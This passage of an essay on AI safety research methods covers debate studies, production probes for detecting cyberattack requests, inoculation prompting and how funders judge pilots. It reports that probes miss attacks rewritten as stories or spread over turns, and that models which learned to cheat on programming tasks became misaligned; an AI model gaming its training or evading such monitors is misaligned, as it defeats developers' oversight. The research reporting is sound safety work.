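This success also depended on details that a pilot could easily have got wrong. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made the criticism less thorough. A critic that didn't learn alongside the model worked no better than having no critic. A team that had tried only one of these two failed versions might have reported a third null result.

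It is still unclear whether people or AI models should judge debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured improvement in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and found that people improved more than AI judges. With debates about little-known scientific and technical developments, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant.

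The human result is weaker than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41% to 50%. Comparison with the consultancy group doesn't rule this out, because that group started at 51% and guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Debate is now a serious candidate for training models, but the best evidence for that use comes from mathematics, where developers need it least because they can check the answers.

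### Probes that had to be rebuilt

The linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders did so mostly on short texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what Google DeepMind had to change before it could use probes in a product to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can do this, but running one on every request is expensive. A probe reads activations that the main model has already computed, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

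A plain linear probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the scores:

probe score = (1/n) × sum of the n token scores

Averaging token scores fails when a short harmful request is buried in a very long prompt. If a request of 100 tokens scores +5 per token and the 900,000 tokens of harmless computer code around it score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. In DeepMind's tests, the plain probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

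Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt catches the buried request, but in a long prompt, some harmless token is also more likely to score highly by chance. The design DeepMind selected for further testing takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
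|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 1% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training an existing type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well as the selected probe, which learned only from short prompts, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design 100 times with different random seeds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts. This helped much less than changing the design, which cut the typical error by more than half.

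Combining the two kinds of detector gave the best results. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

Google now uses probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini, but they are far from a complete defence. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories (the last column of the table) and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

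The 99% miss rate, which could have been a natural reason to drop probes, came from the averaging step. The activations still contained the information the detector needed. When a technique fails at the next stage, a team should find out which part failed before abandoning it. Here the researchers could do that easily because they could change how scores were combined without retraining Gemini.

### Inoculation prompting

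Inoculation prompting went from small experiments to commercial use much faster. When training examples show behaviour the developer doesn't want, the developer adds an instruction to them that asks for that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that the model learns to misbehave when told to, rather than in general.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on a known problem. Models trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers added an instruction to the training examples describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model rarely showed this wider misbehaviour under ordinary prompts. Another team published a similar method the same month and reported that it worked in four settings.

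Simply telling the trained model that it was evil still brought the behaviour back. Telling it that it wrote insecure code partly did so too, and even telling it that it wrote secure code had some effect. In a pilot that used only ordinary prompts, the model would have appeared free of the problem. The technique may still be very useful to a developer worried about accidental misbehaviour, but it offers little protection against a user who wants the model to behave badly.

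The next test was closer to real training. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training then became misaligned in other ways. Changing one line of the prompt to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the models still cheated almost all the time. Anthropic said it had started using the technique in training Claude.

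Adopting the technique so soon was reasonable because a line of text is easy to add and remove. But that also makes its adoption weak evidence of how much it helps, since a company might sensibly use a technique it expected to help only slightly.

### The bias in collecting such cases

These four histories, like those of the techniques that faded, cover methods that are still well known in 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often a promising pilot leads to a lasting technique. Suppose five out of 100 promising pilots do. Someone looking back years later would easily find all five, along with perhaps five failures that were famous enough to remember. Half of the collected cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in 20. The other 90 pilots may have ended after an unpublished repeat of the experiment, or when a researcher changed jobs.

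The debate example has a similar bias. We only know that its early null results were misleading because researchers tried again. When researchers abandon a technique after a bad first test, nobody finds out whether the test was fair. One recovery shows that a null result can mislead, but not how often, and it doesn't justify retesting every failed technique.

With only four cases, almost any pattern among the successes could be a coincidence. The 2017 work on human feedback had a strong baseline and large effects, and both probably helped. But showing that such features predict success would require knowing how many forgotten failures had them too.

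Whether a technique lasts may also depend on things other than safety. People preferred models trained with human feedback, which gave companies a commercial reason to pay for each larger test. A technique that made models equally safe but less pleasant to use might never have been tested beyond summarisation. The reports that probes and inoculation prompting are in use come from the companies that use them, which have more reason to announce adopting a safeguard than dropping one.

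A fairer history would choose its cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, someone could list every safety technique presented at one conference in 2022 and trace what happened to each, writing to the researchers when the published record stops. That would still miss unpublished pilots, so laboratories would have to add their records of abandoned work.

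## How well researchers and funders judge pilots

Deciding whether the honesty method deserves a larger study requires a prior, a value for each point of deception and a guess at how large the bias might be. These are judgements, often made by people with a stake in the answer.

### How often experts agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell good safety proposals from poor ones, so they first had to find out what experts thought of the proposals. The experts judged research plans rather than pilot results, but funders face much the same task when they choose which pilots to pay for.

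The study started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the researchers added some more. The model then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

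Researchers working alone agreed 53% of the time on which of two answers to the same question was better, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement with people outside the conversation was 49%, so discussion didn't help overall. It helped when a researcher reported strong confidence, with agreement at 68%, but those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest cases. For each pair, one researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least 2 points apart, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the labels 77% of the time, but they often had to compare scores from different people because no other expert had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs that another expert had scored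 in full, agreement was 83%. Both figures are too optimistic for a typical funding decision, because the filter removed the close calls.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search would fix these problems. In 23%, the largest group, people had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. That is a disagreement about the prior, and a funder who sees only the average score won't know about it. In another 21%, people weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

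### Agreeing and being right

Low agreement doesn't mean that the experts know nothing. If two people each pick the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a q of about 62%. A majority vote of nine such people would be right 77% of the time. (With 370 comparisons, 53% is also compatible with pure guessing, in which case voting would achieve nothing.)

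By the same formula, 77% agreement means that each side is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. But the formula fails if the experts share a mistake. If ten researchers all overrate a fashionable topic, they will still agree with each other. Comparing a judge with them measures how well the judge has absorbed the field's opinions, and a field can be mistaken about its own techniques for years, as the history of sparse autoencoders suggests.

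The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range that guessing would produce. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

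The models erred partly because they favoured whichever proposal answered the original question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. A team that asks a model to rank its pilots should at least ask twice, once in each order.

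Models do much better when experiments can test their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models plan a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a fixed second model wrote the code. The benchmark measures efficiency by how much computing a planner needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. These problems had a measurable score, and the planner saw each result before choosing the next experiment. A judge in TASTE had neither advantage. The case for letting a model design the honesty method's follow-up is therefore stronger than the case for letting it decide which safety problems matter.

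Teams can check their own judgement in the same way, by writing down a forecast before each follow-up. If the prior used for the honesty method is right, a forecast of 2.3 points for the 2,000-conversation study will typically miss by about 2.6 points, and a forecast of the raw 6 points will miss by about 4.5. After 20 or 30 follow-ups, teams would be able to see fairly clearly whose forecasts deserve weight.

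### What happens when measured gains earn the reward

Even a good judge of pilots may not want to give an honest assessment. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models a company where one group owns a product and other teams propose changes to it. The owner announces how it will score test results and what score a change needs to launch. Each team then decides how many ideas to test and how ambitious to make them. Running more tests with the same resources makes each one noisier. Each team's reward is the total score of its launched ideas, but the owner cares about their true effects.

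A team scored on its raw estimates gets credit for luck. It then runs too many small tests of unambitious ideas, because each test is another chance of a large accidental success. Shrinking every estimate according to its noise before scoring removes the reward for luck.

The honesty team's budget of 3,200 pairs of conversations shows how strong the temptation can be. In the table, true effects again follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a method needs an effect of at least 3 points to justify adopting it. Under raw scoring, the developer adopts any method that measures above 3 points and credits the team with the points above 3. Each method goes into a different model, so the benefits can be summed.

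| Methods tested | Conversations per model for each | Team's credit, raw scores | Developer's true gain, raw scores | Credit and true gain, shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 200 | 12 | −3 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 100 | 39 | −13 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 50 | 124 | −42 | 0.1 |

With raw scores, the team does best by running 64 tiny tests, which is the worst choice for the developer. With shrunken scores, the team's credit equals the developer's expected gain in every row, so both prefer eight tests. Raw scores can harm the developer even if nobody cheats, since every estimate in the table is unbiased and the team may sincerely believe in all its successes.

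Kessler also proves that, under raw scoring and some further assumptions, the problem gets worse as tests take fewer resources. In the limit, the team runs as many tests as it can, all on barely ambitious ideas. This matters for laboratories where AI agents can try dozens of fixes in a weekend.

In 2024, Amazon changed how it scored tests in one part of its business. It was already shrinking its estimates, but it assumed such a wide spread of true effects that the shrunken estimates barely differed from the raw ones. It corrected the spread, adopted new launch criteria in May and began enforcing them through its software in September. Compared with the same five months a year earlier, the number of tests fell by about 15%, the typical standard error fell by more than 30%, and the ratio of the spread of true effects to the noise more than doubled. Launches fell by more than half, yet the model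 implies that testing became about 60% more valuable.

The pattern fits the theory, but the launch criteria changed along with the scoring, so Kessler can't say which mattered. Another part of Amazon that kept raw scoring showed no similar change, which makes a company-wide trend less likely. The 60% was calculated from the model rather than measured from profits, and some of the estimates behind it are imprecise. Judging by Amazon's earlier experience, a developer that lets each team choose its own prior may end up with priors too wide to correct anything.

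### Bonuses, shares and losses nobody pays

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* studies how to pay someone who knows more about an idea than the employer does. An engineer decides whether to run a costly test of a feature, and the company launches it if the noisy result passes a fixed threshold. The company can pay a bonus for each launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the company can deduct the engineer's share of the loss only up to a cap.

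Researchers have a reason to test ideas they know are weak only if the bonus for passing is too large. Suppose the honesty pilot takes $1,000 worth of a researcher's effort to run, and a useless method has a 2.5% chance of passing. Testing a method the researcher knows is useless is then unprofitable if the bonus is below $40,000. A method that removes 6 points has a 36% chance of passing, so it is worth testing for any bonus above about $2,800. A more powerful test would widen the range of bonuses that work.

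Capping researchers' losses can make a bad gamble attractive even if they are paid a share of a method's long-run value, which seems safer because it rewards true effects. A researcher with a 1% share should lose $30,000 when a method does $3 million of harm. If the employer can recover only $5,000, the researcher bears a sixth of that loss but still keeps a full share of the successes.

The best contract depends on how much loss the engineer can bear and on the value both sides expect by default. The paper compares contracts by the fraction of the company's ideal profit that each guarantees, whatever the engineer privately knows. If the default value is zero, a bonus alone is best under any cap on the engineer's loss. If the default value is favourable, the best contract under a moderate cap combines a bonus with a share, but under a very tight cap no contract of this kind guarantees any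 profit.

These are theorems about contracts, with no data on how engineers behave, and they assume that the long-run value eventually becomes known. In safety research it may not, because when a method prevents a rare catastrophe, there is no event to observe. Researchers also get much of their reward through papers, jobs and grants. A positive result therefore works like a launch bonus, and they seldom have to give anything back if the technique later fails. Funders could delay some of the reward, such as by making part of a grant depend on outside replication.

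### Writing the rule down first

The easiest remedy is for the team to write a page before the pilot that lists the main measure, the smallest useful effect, the prior, the sample size and what they will do after each range of results. The page can also include progression criteria for matters such as cost and grader quality.

Without such a page, a team can choose its measure after seeing the data. For example, it might count all deception, only outright lies, or only omissions, or it might use either of two other graders. If these five measures were independent, a useless method would show an improvement of at least 6 points on one or more of them about 24% of the time, compared with 5% for a measure named in advance. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be between 5% and 24%. The team can also lower the smallest effect it considers useful. After months of work, it may accept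 an expected effect of 2 points, even though adopting the method would lose $1 million.

Amazon's enforced criteria are the closest thing to a field trial of this remedy, but the scoring changed at the same time, so they are weak evidence that commitment alone helps. The arithmetic is stronger support for commitment. A written rule also needs to allow exceptions, because the team may find that its grader is broken. The team can depart from the plan if it records why and also reports the result under the original rule.

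### Baselines and repeats by other people

Researchers who have spent months on a method rarely put as much work into the baseline they compare it with. The sparse-autoencoder probes lost more than half of their wins over standard methods once those methods got the same improvement. The same researchers ran both sides of that comparison, so it is evidence for putting equal effort into both methods, not for using a separate team. A separate team is one way to get equal effort if it is rewarded for producing a strong baseline. A small laboratory could have one colleague tune the baseline, with as many attempts as the method's inventors had, and keep the final test conversations hidden from both.

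Repeating a pilot independently also protects against luck. If one method in 20 reduces deception by 10.5 points and the rest do nothing, a method that shows a significant improvement in one pilot of the usual size has about a 63% chance of working. An independent repeat costs another $4,000, and if it also shows a significant improvement, the chance rises to about 98%. But the repeat will miss a fifth of the methods that work, so a single failure shouldn't rule a method out.

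That gain depends on the second team making different mistakes. If all the false successes came from a flaw in a grader that both teams used, every one of them would recur, and a second success would not raise the 63%. The repeat should therefore use a new grader and new scenarios. AI agents can make repeats cheap, but two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A team whose reward depends on launches also has little reason to repeat its own success, so the funder usually has to pay someone else to do it.

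### Publishing null results

Unpublished failures distort the prior that later teams use. Among 50 pilots like the honesty team's, true effects might average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers publish only the pilots with estimates of at least 4 points, about ten will appear. Their estimated reductions will average 6.7 points, but their true reductions will average 2.6. A newcomer who uses the published record as a prior would think a 6-point reduction was ordinary.

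The same thing happened on a large scale with the academic trials of nudges. Some safety researchers publish disappointing results, as Google DeepMind's team did when it changed course on sparse autoencoders. But the failure of an obscure technique, unlike that of a famous one, usually doesn't make an interesting paper. Entries in a shared register could be much shorter than a paper, giving only the method, the model, the number of conversations, the estimate and its standard error.

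A register of pilot results needs to include standard errors. If a pilot has only 36% power to detect a 6-point reduction, "no significant effect" is hardly evidence that the method doesn't achieve one, and a register full of such results could lead researchers to abandon good ideas. Research on debate might have stopped after two null results if nobody had looked at what the judges in those studies could see.

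### Whether strict rules kill exploration

Many discoveries begin when someone notices something they weren't looking for. A researcher who must justify every measure in advance may stop exploring, and a funder who demands a power calculation for a $100 experiment will get fewer experiments. These are good reasons not to impose such requirements on early work, where trying many ideas is valuable because each can be tested quickly, even if the tests are crude.

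The usual reply is to apply the rules only when a team asks to scale up. Until then, the team can change graders, drop scenarios and follow hunches. It then writes down what it found as a hypothesis and tests it on fresh conversations, so that nobody can shape the result after the fact. For the honesty method, a fresh pilot costs only $4,000, compared with $60,000 for the best-sized follow-up and $3 million for adoption.

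I find the reply mostly convincing, with one reservation.

A rule for deciding which pilots to scale up also affects what people explore, because they learn which projects pass. At Amazon, the change seems to have pushed teams towards bolder ideas. In safety research, such a rule could instead discourage work on techniques that would help only in far more capable models, since no pilot on a small model could pass. Funders who want such work need a separate budget for it, with its own written criteria for progress.

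The gate also has to apply at a definite point, because spending often grows by small steps, with another training run one week and a slightly larger model the next, and nobody asks for permission to scale up. A limit on total spending solves this. The honesty team could agree that once it has spent ten times the cost of the first pilot, it will write the page and collect fresh data before spending more.
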